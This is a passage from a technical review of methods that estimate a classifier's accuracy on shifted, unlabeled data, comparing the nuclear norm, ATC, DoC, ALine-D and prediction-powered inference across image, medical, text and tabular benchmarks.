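|---|---|---|
| Rows | (0.9, 0.1) twice, (0.1, 0.9) twice | (0.9, 0.1) four times |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Singular values | 1.41 and 1.13 | 1.81 and 0 |
| Normalized nuclear norm | 0.90 | 0.64 |

If two of the four inputs belong to each class, the collapsed model is right on half of them. Average confidence would estimate 90%, while the nuclear norm correctly falls to 0.64. But this score is not an accuracy estimate, and only a regression could turn it into one. An even split doesn't guarantee good predictions either, since a model that always swapped the two classes would get the same 0.90. If all four inputs belonged to the first class, the collapsed model would be right every time and would still score 0.64.

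In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the nuclear norm and 11 other scores on four kinds of synthetic shift. The nuclear norm's average R² was between 0.975 and 0.992 on each kind. This supports the earlier results of 0.979 on ImageNet, 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and 0.989 on a set of bird species. Some comparisons between scores are less stable. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, ATC's R² on corrupted ImageNet images was 0.888 in the 2023 paper but 0.409 in the 2025 one, while the nuclear norm's was 0.967 in both.

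The nuclear norm is less reliable when classes are uneven. When Deng, Tu and colleagues made some classes rarer in the target data, it remained reliable only while the rarest class was at least 40% as frequent as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences remained reliable at every level of imbalance tested. In medical screening, where most patients are healthy, the imbalance would usually be far beyond the nuclear norm's limit. Deng, Tu and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with the expected class frequencies instead of an even split, which would require knowing or estimating those frequencies.

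*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses another matrix norm, which does not measure the spread. It raises every entry of the prediction matrix to the fourth power, averages the results and takes the fourth root. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues prove that this score depends only on the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, so it is 0.76 for both matrices in the example.

*MANO* also changes how logits become probabilities. The exponential in softmax magnifies errors in large logits, so when a test on the whole dataset suggests poor calibration, *MANO* replaces e^q with 1 + q + q²/2. Logits of 4 and 0 then give a top probability of 0.93 instead of 0.98. But the polynomial rises again as logits fall below −1, so a class with a logit of −4 gets the same weight as one with a logit of 2.

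The two groups' results conflict on which norm is better. Xie and colleagues report that *MANO* beat the nuclear norm across 12 benchmarks. But in tests by Deng, Tu and colleagues, *MANO* had a lower average R² than the nuclear norm on all four kinds of shift, with values from 0.81 to 0.93.

### Does the fitted line hold for a new shift?

Most of these R² values measure how well the line fits the datasets it was fitted to, not new ones. Even a high R² leaves some error. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error is about 2 points at an R² of 0.98 and about 4 points at 0.92.

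Good fits on artificial corruptions often do not carry over to natural shifts. Xie and colleagues computed R² for several scores, averaged here over three networks:

| Score | CIFAR-10-C | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Rotation accuracy | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Projection norm | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Gradient score | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

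These lines were fitted to the natural shifts, so a line fitted to corruptions could only do worse on them. The Office-31 values are rough because its three image collections give only six source-target pairs. Office-Home has 12 pairs, and the projection norm did no better there.

Accuracy may be easier to predict under corruptions because they resemble each other. Blur, noise and fog all remove information, so a dataset further from the source is usually also harder to classify. A natural shift can make images different without making them harder to classify, as with Caltech, or change which classes are common.

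There is better evidence that the nuclear norm transfers. Deng, Suh and colleagues fitted a line to corrupted ImageNet images and plotted six real datasets against it, including sketches and artistic renderings. All six lay close to the line, whereas the confidence-based scores were far off for the sketches and for ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. Still, six datasets with the same source are a small sample of possible shifts.

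Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their method assumes the synthetic transformations can approximate the real shift. If the target contained only ambiguous or deliberately misleading images, the regression would still return an estimate, but it would be wrong. Yu, Yang and colleagues tested such a case with CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network. Using a line fitted to ordinary corruptions, they estimated an error of 28.1% from the projection norm, when the true error was 100%. The confidence-based scores gave error estimates below 0%.

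A wider variety of synthetic datasets would help with some shifts. A hospital could vary the color and sharpness of its labeled slides to imitate other laboratories' stains and scanners, but this would not create an unfamiliar type of tumor. Because every synthetic image keeps its original label, the regression also can't learn what happens when the labeling rule changes. Liu and colleagues add that methods based on comparing datasets tend to be slow and specific to one type of data. Blurring and rotation, for instance, have no obvious equivalent for patient records.

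A score can still rank models by accuracy without a regression to convert it into an accuracy estimate. Deng, Tu and colleagues used the nuclear norm to rank 45 tumor classifiers on the unlabeled Camelyon17 target data, and its rank correlation with their true accuracies was 0.77. Such a ranking could help a hospital choose among several classifiers, but not decide whether the chosen one reaches 75% accuracy.

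## How the estimators compare on real-world shifts

No estimator is best in every comparison, and the ranking can reverse between two papers that use the same dataset. However, some results recur across papers by different authors, and many of the disagreements have identifiable causes.

### Two comparisons from 2022

Garg and colleagues tested ATC against earlier estimators on images and text. The table gives average errors in percentage points on five groups of natural shifts. RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, and the Amazon task is to predict star ratings from review text. The first error column is for average confidence (AC) without temperature scaling, and the other columns are with it. "Disagreement" is the GDE estimate from two training runs.

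| Target data | AC, unscaled | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| FMoW | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| RxRx1 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 16.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row of the table. The paper describes it as two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Its lead was larger than that on the new versions of ImageNet, but on the other four datasets its error was only 8 to 39% lower than that of the next best method.

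Disagreement did worst on the two text datasets. The classifiers there were fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, and copies of one pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes.

Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D with the same estimators a few months later:

| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | AC | DoC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
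| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

Agreement rates don't form a clear line on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. ALine-D still beat earlier methods on Camelyon17, but on iWildCam AC had the lower error, 4.46 against 4.95, although Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D did better on both. For AC, DoC and ATC, they reported the better of the results with and without temperature scaling. Users could not make that choice without target labels, so they may not get AC's half-point lead in practice.

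The results for FMoW and RxRx1 differ greatly between the two tables. On FMoW, AC was off by 12.8 points in one paper and 2.9 in the other. On RxRx1, ATC was more accurate than DoC in the first table, but DoC was about four times as accurate as ATC in the second. The averages cover different things. Garg and colleagues used one type of network per dataset and averaged over target sets and four training runs, while Baek and colleagues averaged over large collections, usually of 150 or more models.

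A later comparison by Deng, Tu and colleagues supports two of the findings in the second table. They measured how well each estimator ranks models by true performance, which they took to be the F1 score on iWildCam and Camelyon17. On iWildCam, AC again did better than ATC, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.84. On Camelyon17, AC (0.19), DoC (0.05) and ATC (0.11) were all nearly useless.

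### Medical images

When a disease is rare, an estimate of accuracy can be nearly right even if the estimate of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is badly wrong. Suppose a model flags 20 of 1,000 X-rays with an average confidence of 0.9, but only 8 of those 20 patients are ill. Average confidence then estimates precision at 90%, when it is actually 40%. The same error changes the accuracy estimate by only one percentage point, because it involves only 10 of the 1,000 X-rays.

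Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, therefore estimated the whole confusion matrix. Their version of ATC treats positive and negative predictions separately:

1. On source data, choose a threshold for the positive predictions so that the share of them above it equals the share that are right. Choose a second threshold for the negative predictions in the same way.
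2. On target data, count positive predictions above their threshold as true positives and the rest as false positives.
3. Count negative predictions above their threshold as true negatives and the rest as false negatives.
4. Compute the desired measure from the four counts.

For example, if 60 of 100 positive predictions and 855 of 900 negative ones are above their thresholds, the estimated accuracy is 91.5%, precision is 60%, and sensitivity is 60/(60 + 45), or 57%. Flühmann and colleagues split DoC the same way, correcting confidence separately for each group. The unsplit versions replace accuracy with another measure. To estimate sensitivity, unsplit ATC chooses the threshold so that the share of all source inputs above it equals the model's sensitivity on the source data.

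They used three public collections of chest X-rays (CheXpertPlus, PadChest and one from the NIH), each with more than 110,000 images. On each collection they trained three networks, to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They then tested each of the nine networks on the other two collections. The table gives average errors over these 18 real shifts, with AUC on a scale of 0 to 100:

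| Measure | AC | ATC | ATC, split | DoC | DoC, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Specificity | 10.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Sensitivity | 12.4 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 18.8 |
| Precision | 47.6 | 23.6 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| AUC | 7.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Split ATC was best on every measure except AUC. Flühmann and colleagues call their split estimators reliable on real shifts, which is reasonable for accuracy and specificity (the share of healthy patients that the model correctly clears). But even the best precision estimates were off by 15 points on average, so a hospital could not tell from them whether 60% or 75% of flagged patients were ill. Without a shift, every version of ATC and DoC estimated precision to within one point on average, while AC was already off by 47. Calibrating each class separately greatly reduced the calibration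 error but did not consistently improve AC's estimates.

Flühmann and colleagues also resampled the CheXpertPlus test images so that the share of patients with fluid around the lungs ranged from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% originally. All the estimators had trouble far from 38%. To see how the split versions can fail, suppose a model's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%, as label shift implies. When prevalence falls from 38% to 5%, precision falls from 83% to 30%, because most positive predictions are now for healthy patients. The model flags 135 of 1,000 target patients. If the estimator still counts 83% of positive and 88% of negative predictions as right, it will estimate 112 true positives and 104 false negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 52% instead of 80%. The accuracy estimate would be 87.3%, close to the true 89.5%, so it would not reveal the error in sensitivity.

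In the experiment, the split estimators only partly tracked the changes in precision. The unsplit estimators did better on sensitivity and specificity, which prevalence does not affect, but worse on precision. Flühmann and colleagues did not include methods designed for label shift, such as the correction by Lipton and colleagues.

In another test, Flühmann and colleagues added two white bars to some of the X-rays and trained a network on the result. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient was ill and absent if the patient was healthy. The researchers then varied this share from 0 to 100% in the target data. As more images broke the pattern, the network's true performance fell, and the estimates fell too, but not by enough. When fewer images broke the pattern than in training, the estimates were too low. The researchers call this a covariate shift, but the bars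 also become weaker evidence of illness, so the probability of illness given the image changes as well.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, training on one collection and testing on seven from other institutions. AC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 20.8 points, or 11.0 after temperature scaling. DoC was off by 15.3 points, ATC by 8.3 and MOVAL by 3.9. The 43% improvement they report matches the difference between MOVAL and temperature-scaled ATC, which was off by 6.9 points. But ATC was off by only 4.9 points when it used the energy score, an existing confidence measure based on raw logits. MOVAL also averages three estimators that Li and colleagues chose separately for each task and measure. If they used target results to choose them, a hospital without labels could not do the same.

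As with the chest X-rays, accuracy was easier to estimate than other measures. Across the skin lesions and two sets of corrupted photographs, MOVAL's average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision.

### Text and tabular data

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, included a baseline that both 2022 tables lack, which is to assume that accuracy has not changed. The text task was to decide whether a review is positive, with reviews from Yelp, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. Moreo trained classifiers based on three small language models on each source and tested them on mixtures of source and target reviews, from no shift to a complete one. LEAP, one of the methods tested, first estimates the new class frequencies and then solves a set of linear equations for the accuracy. The table averages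 the errors, in points, over the three language models and two targets for each source:

| Trained on | Accuracy unchanged | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| IMDb | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

ATC and DoC helped most for the classifiers trained on Yelp, where the baseline was furthest off. For those trained on Rotten Tomatoes, every estimator did worse than assuming no change. Users don't know in advance which situation they face. The estimates also got worse as the share of target reviews rose.

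Moreo simulated label shift by resampling ten tabular datasets to class frequencies between 0 and 100%, and tested four kinds of classifier on each. The average error was about 11 points for the baseline, 8 for ATC, and 5 for both DoC and LEAP. LEAP, which uses a frequency estimate designed for label shift, was among the best methods on these datasets but hardly better than the baseline on the reviews.

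ATC did especially badly with nearest-neighbor classifiers, where its average error was 12.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the baseline and 3.5 for DoC. These classifiers took a vote among ten neighbors, so their confidence could take only six values, from 0.5 to 1. Many inputs had the same score, so often no threshold left the right share of source inputs below it. This probably explains much of ATC's error.

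Moreo also proves that estimating accuracy and estimating class frequencies are equivalent problems, so a perfect method for either would solve the other. For example, a classifier that labels everything positive has an accuracy equal to the fraction of positives, so a method that could estimate any classifier's accuracy would also give the class frequencies. It makes sense, then, that the best accuracy estimator depends on how those frequencies change.

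### Why rankings differ between papers

The measured errors depend heavily on which models are tested and how well they are calibrated. On CIFAR-10-C, AC's average error was 6.6 points in tests by Liu and colleagues, 9.1 by Lu and colleagues, 11.9 by Garg and colleagues and 35.3 by Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues reproduced most of this range with a single type of network, trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes. AC was off by 32.6 points before temperature scaling and 6.5 after. A new method can therefore look much better if it is compared with AC on uncalibrated models.

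Baek and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were less accurate for models that did badly on the target data, while ALine-D's were about equally accurate for good and bad models. A test collection with many weak models therefore favors ALine-D.

Papers report more similar errors when they use similar models and the same target images. On CIFAR-10.1, Liu and colleagues found average errors of 4.8 points for AC and 1.3 for ATC, and Baek and colleagues found 4.5 and 1.2. On CIFAR-10.2, the errors were 8.0 and 4.6 in one paper and 8.2 and 4.4 in the other.

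An overall average also depends on which shifts it includes. Deng, Tu and colleagues report an average R² of 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for ATC across four groups of datasets. On images with simulated three-dimensional effects such as fog and camera motion, ATC scored slightly higher than the nuclear norm, at 0.985 against 0.975. On bird species it scored much lower, at 0.761 against 0.989. If more of the datasets had simulated three-dimensional effects, the two averages would be closer.

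Artificial corruptions are easy to produce in large numbers, so they can dominate an average. Li and colleagues tested 197 shifts for classification, but only the seven skin-lesion collections were natural. *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (2023) offers a broader and more realistic collection of test sets for the CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained with the CORAL method were 70% to 99% accurate on different parts of it, so it covers both mild and severe drops in accuracy.

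The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of estimators. On Camelyon17, ALine-D had the lowest average error in the table from Baek and colleagues, but in *ODP-Bench* the method based on agreement-on-the-line ranked models almost backwards. The two papers used different models, but the same models could produce both results. If three models are 70, 72 and 74% accurate and the estimates are 74, 72 and 70%, the average error is 2.7 points although the ranking is reversed. The overlap-aware bound of Mishra and Liu has a lower average error than the original critic bound, but also lower coverage.

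Some methods also use more information than others. ALine-D needs a collection of models, and FRAP, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, needs a foundation model that can recognize the classes. In Moreo's tests, DoC used a regression fitted to labeled samples that imitated the type of shift in the test, which Moreo acknowledges may have given it an advantage. Its good results there are evidence that it works when the user knows what kind of shift to expect, but not necessarily otherwise.

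Finally, most comparisons come from researchers who are proposing one of the methods. Garg, Baek, Flühmann, Li and Deng, each working with colleagues, all found that their own method was the best overall. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers develop a method on the kinds of data they later test it on, they know how to set it up well, and a new method that loses is harder to publish.

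A method's results in other people's papers are therefore more informative, and ATC has the most of these. It did well in several. Liu and colleagues found that its average error on CIFAR-10-C was 2.3 points, compared with 4.2 and 5.1 for the two versions of their own method. On FMoW, its error was within a quarter of a point of ALine-D's. But its estimates were off by 12 points on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and on the census records used by Białek and colleagues they were barely better than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

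## Failures under new subpopulations, spurious features and adversarially chosen data

Estimated accuracy is usually too high when the target data contains subclasses the model has never seen, when a spurious feature stops matching the class, or when someone chooses the inputs to cause mistakes. These shifts produce some of the largest estimation errors.

### New subclasses of familiar classes

In a BREEDS-style dataset, the class "dog" might contain some breeds in the source and different breeds in the target. Garg and colleagues measured estimation errors on familiar subclasses and on new ones. Both groups of target sets included newly collected photographs and artificial corruptions, so the main difference between them is the subclasses. The table gives average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. "Disagreement" is the GDE estimate from two training runs.

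| Dataset | ATC, familiar | ATC, new | Average confidence, familiar | Average confidence, new | Disagreement, familiar | Disagreement, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 16.6 | 29.6 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three methods throughout, but its error on Living-17 nearly tripled with new subclasses. The other two methods' errors roughly doubled on every dataset.

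ATC fits its threshold on source data so that the number of wrong predictions above it equals the number of right predictions below it. This balance isn't guaranteed for dog breeds missing from the source data. If a new breed resembles a fox, the network may predict "fox" with high confidence. Each such image adds a wrong prediction above the threshold without adding a right one below it.

Labeled data from other shifts helps only if those shifts are similar to the target shift. Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for difference of confidences (DoC) on shifts that involved familiar subclasses, then applied it to the new subclasses of Living-17. The regression reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any regression. The fitted line did not match the new subclasses because the relationship between estimated and true accuracy was different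 for them.

These averages do not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. But Rosenfeld and Garg, who included shifts from all four BREEDS datasets, found that overestimates of accuracy grow as true accuracy falls. An estimator that predicts only part of each drop would produce this pattern. If source accuracy is 90% and the estimator predicts three quarters of every drop, its estimate is 2.5 points too high when true accuracy is 80%, and 15 points too high when it is 30%.

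The pattern can also appear without any overall bias. Suppose an estimator gives 70% for three target sets whose true accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%. It is right on average but 10 points too high on the set with the lowest accuracy. This cannot fully explain the results, because ATC and average confidence overestimated accuracy on most shifts.

### A background cue that reverses

Suppose a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs using equal numbers of photographs of each, where 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The background is a useful cue, so the network partly relies on it. It is right on 98% of images with the animal's usual background, with an average confidence of 93%. It is right on only 40% of images with the unusual background, but its average confidence on them is still 85%.

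A second network trained on the same data has the same accuracies. On the images with unusual backgrounds, both networks are wrong 50% of the time and both are right 30% of the time, so they agree on 80%. They agree on 98% of the other images. As the usual backgrounds become rarer, the totals change as follows:

| Images with the usual background | True accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement |
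|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (source) | 92.2% | 92.2% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 10% (cue reversed) | 45.8% | 85.8% | 81.8% |

Temperature scaling would have nothing to correct, because average confidence equals accuracy on the source. But this match depended on the share of usual backgrounds, and once the cue reverses, average confidence is 40 points too high and agreement is 36 points too high. ALine-D corrects for the gap between agreement and accuracy on the source, but with a slope of 1 it would still overestimate accuracy, at 71%.

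ATC may do better, as it does in the toy model where its threshold transfers exactly. In this example, its estimate would be exact if 2% of images with usual backgrounds and 60% of those with unusual ones had confidences below the threshold. If the shares were 5% and 33%, the same 7.8% of source images would fall below the threshold, but ATC would estimate an accuracy of about 70% after the reversal. Labeled source data could show which case applies, if it contains enough unusual backgrounds and someone thinks to examine them separately.

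Yu and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for confidence-based methods, because a model that has learned a spurious correlation can remain confident where it fails. However, the estimation error depends on how strongly the model relies on the spurious correlation. In the tests reported in *ALSA*, average confidence and ATC were both off by less than two points even on Waterbirds, a common test of spurious correlation between birds and their backgrounds.

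### Curved trends and shared mistakes

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested whether source and target accuracies still follow a line when some groups are rare in training. They trained 500 models on each of several datasets. A majority group made up about 90% of the source and half of the target, so

source accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy,

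target accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

In three datasets, group membership was spuriously correlated with class. For example, one contained mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs. In three others, one group was rare but this correlation was absent.

After the probit transform, the models' accuracies on the two groups followed a line when there was no spurious cue and a curve when there was one. In part of the curve's range, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. For example, a model that is right on 95% of the majority and 50% of the minority has a source accuracy of 90.5% and a target accuracy of 72.5%. Another, with 98% and 40%, has a higher source accuracy of 92.2% but a lower target accuracy of 69%. Choosing between them by source accuracy would therefore select the model that does worse on the target.

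A controlled experiment supports the view that the cue causes the curvature. Liang and colleagues kept the number of training images, the class sizes and the numbers of vehicles and animals fixed, and varied only how strongly the spurious cue predicted the class. The relationship became more curved as the cue became more predictive. The curve also appeared with models trained from scratch and with three training methods designed for distribution shift.

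Agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly on the datasets without a spurious cue. On the others, agreement followed a separate curve above the accuracy curve. Liang and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement-on-the-line would systematically overestimate accuracy there. They attribute this to different models learning the same cue and therefore making similar mistakes. The evidence comes from the positions of the curves rather than from finished accuracy estimates, so it establishes the direction of the error better than its size. A strongly curved agreement trend would lower R², so ALine's check for linearity might catch some of these cases.

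In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) compared 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They defined features as the main directions of variation in each network's last internal layer and matched similar features across networks. A few features occurred in many images, and the networks were more likely to learn these. Pairs of networks with more features in common tended to make more of the same mistakes.

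From these observations they built a simplified mathematical model with two classes. Some inputs contain a few "dominant" features, which are common in the data, and others contain more numerous "rare" ones. A classifier is right if it has learned any of an input's features, and guesses otherwise. Two classifiers that both guess usually make the same guess if they have any features in common. With the paper's default settings, the formulas give:

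| Inputs | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| With dominant features | 96% | 92% |
| With rare features | 58% | 79% |
| Source mix, 30% rare | 84% | 88% |
| Hypothetical target, 70% rare | 69% | 83% |

In the last row, the classifiers stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes. The gap between agreement and accuracy then grows from 4 to 14 points. Inputs with unfamiliar features are enough to cause this, even without a misleading background, because the classifiers make similar guesses on them. This extends the model beyond what Jiang, Baek and Kolter tested, since their experiments involved no shift between training and test data.

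In one of those experiments, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images into five groups by how blue they were, then trained and tested networks within each group. Agreement exceeded accuracy by 7 to 10 points in the three least blue groups and by 5 in the other two, compared with 4 or 5 points on the whole dataset. The groups were the same size, so the amount of training data cannot explain the difference between them. The images in the least blue group looked more varied, which fits the idea that rare features widen the gap. Disagreement can therefore be a poor estimate of error even without a shift, depending on which images a dataset contains.

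### Inputs chosen to cause mistakes

Natural shifts can be severe, but nobody selects them to defeat a particular model. Rosenfeld and Garg rely on this when they assume that a critic can find a worse labeling than the true one. Other estimators rely on it less explicitly, because the main evidence for them is that they perform well on shifts that nobody chose to make them fail.

A sender with a copy of a spam filter could write several versions of each message and send only one that the filter accepts. The filter might catch 95% of ordinary spam but none of these messages. Its average confidence that they are harmless would still be high, because the sender had discarded every version that would have lowered it.

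Small changes to images can also make accuracy estimates unreliable, as happened with both the projection norm and the confidence-based scores on altered CIFAR-10 images.

Marchant and colleagues ran a harder test in 2025, altering target images to push the critic bound below the true error. They took networks trained on nine image datasets and altered none, an eighth, a quarter or half of the target images, limiting how much each pixel could change. They chose the changes using the correct labels and the network itself, so the simulated attacker had more information than many real ones would.

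They compared three losses for training the critic: Rosenfeld and Garg's original loss, their own corrected one, and one from a method for detecting harmful shifts. Training with the corrected loss gave the largest disagreement discrepancy in 87.5% of cases on the unaltered images, and in every case when half the images were altered.

However, the bounds themselves did not keep up with the errors. The table shows averages for 15 of the 17 pairs of source and target datasets, with the number of failed bounds in parentheses:

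| | No images altered | Half altered |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 38% | 58% |
| Bound, harmful-shift loss | 46% (4 failed) | 44% (12 failed) |
| Bound, original loss | 69% (0 failed) | 67% (9 failed) |
| Bound, corrected loss | 78% (1 failed) | 77% (4 failed) |

The true error rose by 20 points, but all three average bounds fell slightly. On one set of FMoW satellite images, the error rose from 41.5% to 68.6% while the original bound fell from 71.2% to 67.2%, so a user who saw only the bound would have thought the model was doing a little better.

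This case violates the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. The alterations cause the network to misclassify images, but they also make it hard for a critic to disagree with the network on those images while agreeing with it on source images. Each image keeps its correct label, so the rule connecting images to labels need not have changed. Importance weighting would still fail, because the source contains no altered images to give more weight.

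The corrected loss did best with half the images altered, even though Marchant and colleagues had chosen the changes to mislead a critic trained with that loss. But some of its success comes from very loose bounds. With half the images altered, it gave an error bound of 100%, which cannot fail, for six of the 15 pairs. Its bounds failed for four of the other nine. The original loss gave a bound of 100% for four pairs, and its bounds failed for nine of the other 11.

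Marchant and colleagues write that the corrected loss had the fewest failures at every level of alteration, but on the unaltered images it failed once and the original loss did not fail. They also caution against reading much into individual pairs, because they ran each attack only once.

### Signs visible without labels

A large gap between two estimates is one warning sign that a user can see without labels. On the new subclasses of Living-17, average confidence was off by 26.1 points on average and ATC by 11.4, so the two estimates must have differed by at least 14.7 points on average. Such a gap means that at least one estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't show which one, and both can be too high.

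The method for detecting harmful shifts also trains a critic to disagree with the deployed model on target inputs, and raises an alarm if the disagreement rate is higher than expected without a shift. Marchant and colleagues tested it on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With only ten target patients, the AUC for telling shifted from unshifted samples was 0.82 with the method's own loss and 0.91 with the corrected loss. With 50 patients, it was above 0.99 for both. However, the alarm does not estimate accuracy, and the test did not use patients chosen to evade detection.

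Users who suspect a particular cue can look for it directly. In the example of cats and dogs, half the images are indoors both before and after the reversal, so counting backgrounds would reveal nothing. But the share of images on which the prediction contradicts the background, such as an outdoor "cat", rises from 5.8% to 36.2%. Labeled source data shows that such contradictions occur on 2% of images with the usual background and 40% of those with the unusual one. If m is the target share of unusual backgrounds, then

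2(1 − m) + 40m = 36.2,

which gives m = 0.9 and an estimated accuracy of 45.8%, exactly the true value. This works because the example satisfies sparse joint shift: the mix of animals changes within each background, but indoor cats look the same as before. The user has to know about the cue, and the source needs enough unusual cases for measuring the two rates.

This approach fails if the network uses only the background. Its accuracy is 90% on the source data and falls to 10% when the cue reverses. Half the images are still indoors, so the network produces the same mix of predictions and confidences as before. Other networks that rely only on the background still agree with it on every image. The network's features contain no information about the animal, so a critic that uses them detects no discrepancy. The upper bound on error stays at 10%, apart from the allowance for chance, while the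 true error is 90%.

Domain-adversarial training can hide errors in a similar way, by making source and target features look alike. In both cases, comparing the original images might still reveal a change, but not how much it affects accuracy. If only the labeling rule changes, the distribution of images stays the same, and no comparison without labels can detect the problem. A few labels would be enough to reveal the background-only network's failure, since it would get about nine of the first ten images wrong.

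## Adding a small labeled sample

The estimators described so far all assume something about the missing labels, so none works for every shift. Labeling a random sample of target inputs removes the need for such an assumption. The share of the sample that the model classifies correctly is an unbiased estimate of target accuracy, whether the shift changed the inputs, the class frequencies or the rule for what counts as pneumonia.

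Even a small labeled sample competes well with estimators that use no labels. If accuracy is p, the estimate from n labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 labels, this is at most 5 points, and the average error, which is about 0.8 times the standard error, is at most about 4 points. That is smaller than ALine-D's average error on Camelyon17 (5.5 points) but larger than its average error on FMoW (1.3 points). For a model with 60% accuracy, matching the FMoW figure would take about 900 labels.

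### Correcting an automatic estimate

An estimate from labels alone ignores all the unlabeled inputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Let y be 1 if the model's output is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be an automatic guess at y, such as another model's verdict. Accuracy is the average of y, which equals the average of f plus the average of y − f. Computing f takes no labels, so a large number of inputs, N, can contribute to its average. The average of y − f comes from the n labeled inputs:

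estimate = average of f over N inputs + average of (y − f) over n labeled inputs.

If an automatic grader passes too many outputs, the first term is too high, but the second term is lower by the same amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however inaccurate the grader is. Survey statisticians know this formula as the difference estimator. Its variance is

Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

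For example, suppose a grader marks 84% of 10,000 outputs correct, and people check a random 200 of them:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 154 | 16 |
| Grader: wrong | 4 | 26 |

On these 200, the grader passes 85% and people pass 79%, so the grader is too generous by 6 points. The estimated accuracy is 84 − 6 = 78%. The two differ on 10% of the sample, so Var(y − f) is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the standard error is

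√(0.0964/200 + 0.1344/10,000) = 2.2 points.

The formula treats the 200 labeled examples and the 10,000 as separate samples, but the overlap is so small that it hardly matters. The 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 79% with a standard error of 2.9 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.2 points using only labels would take about 335 of them.

If N is large, the method helps when Var(y − f) is smaller than Var(y), which is p(1 − p). In the example, Var(y − f) is 0.096 and Var(y) is 0.166. A more accurate model requires a more accurate grader, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. For a model that is 95% accurate, p(1 − p) is only 0.0475, so a grader that errs on 5% of outputs, equally often in each direction, would make the estimate slightly worse.

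Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on scientific data. With it, they needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, and 21 instead of 35 to show that the Amazon had lost forest. In every application, treating the predictions as true labels gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

### Guarding against a poor grader

Suppose the grader still passes 85% of the sample and people still pass 79%, but they differ on 60 items instead of 20. The grader alone passes 36 of these, and people alone pass the other 24. We would expect about this many disagreements if the grader's verdicts were unrelated to people's. The estimate is still 78%, but its standard error is 3.9 points, which is larger than the standard error from using the labels alone.

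Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the automatic estimate a weight, λ:

estimate = average of y + λ × (average of f over N inputs − average of f over n labeled inputs).

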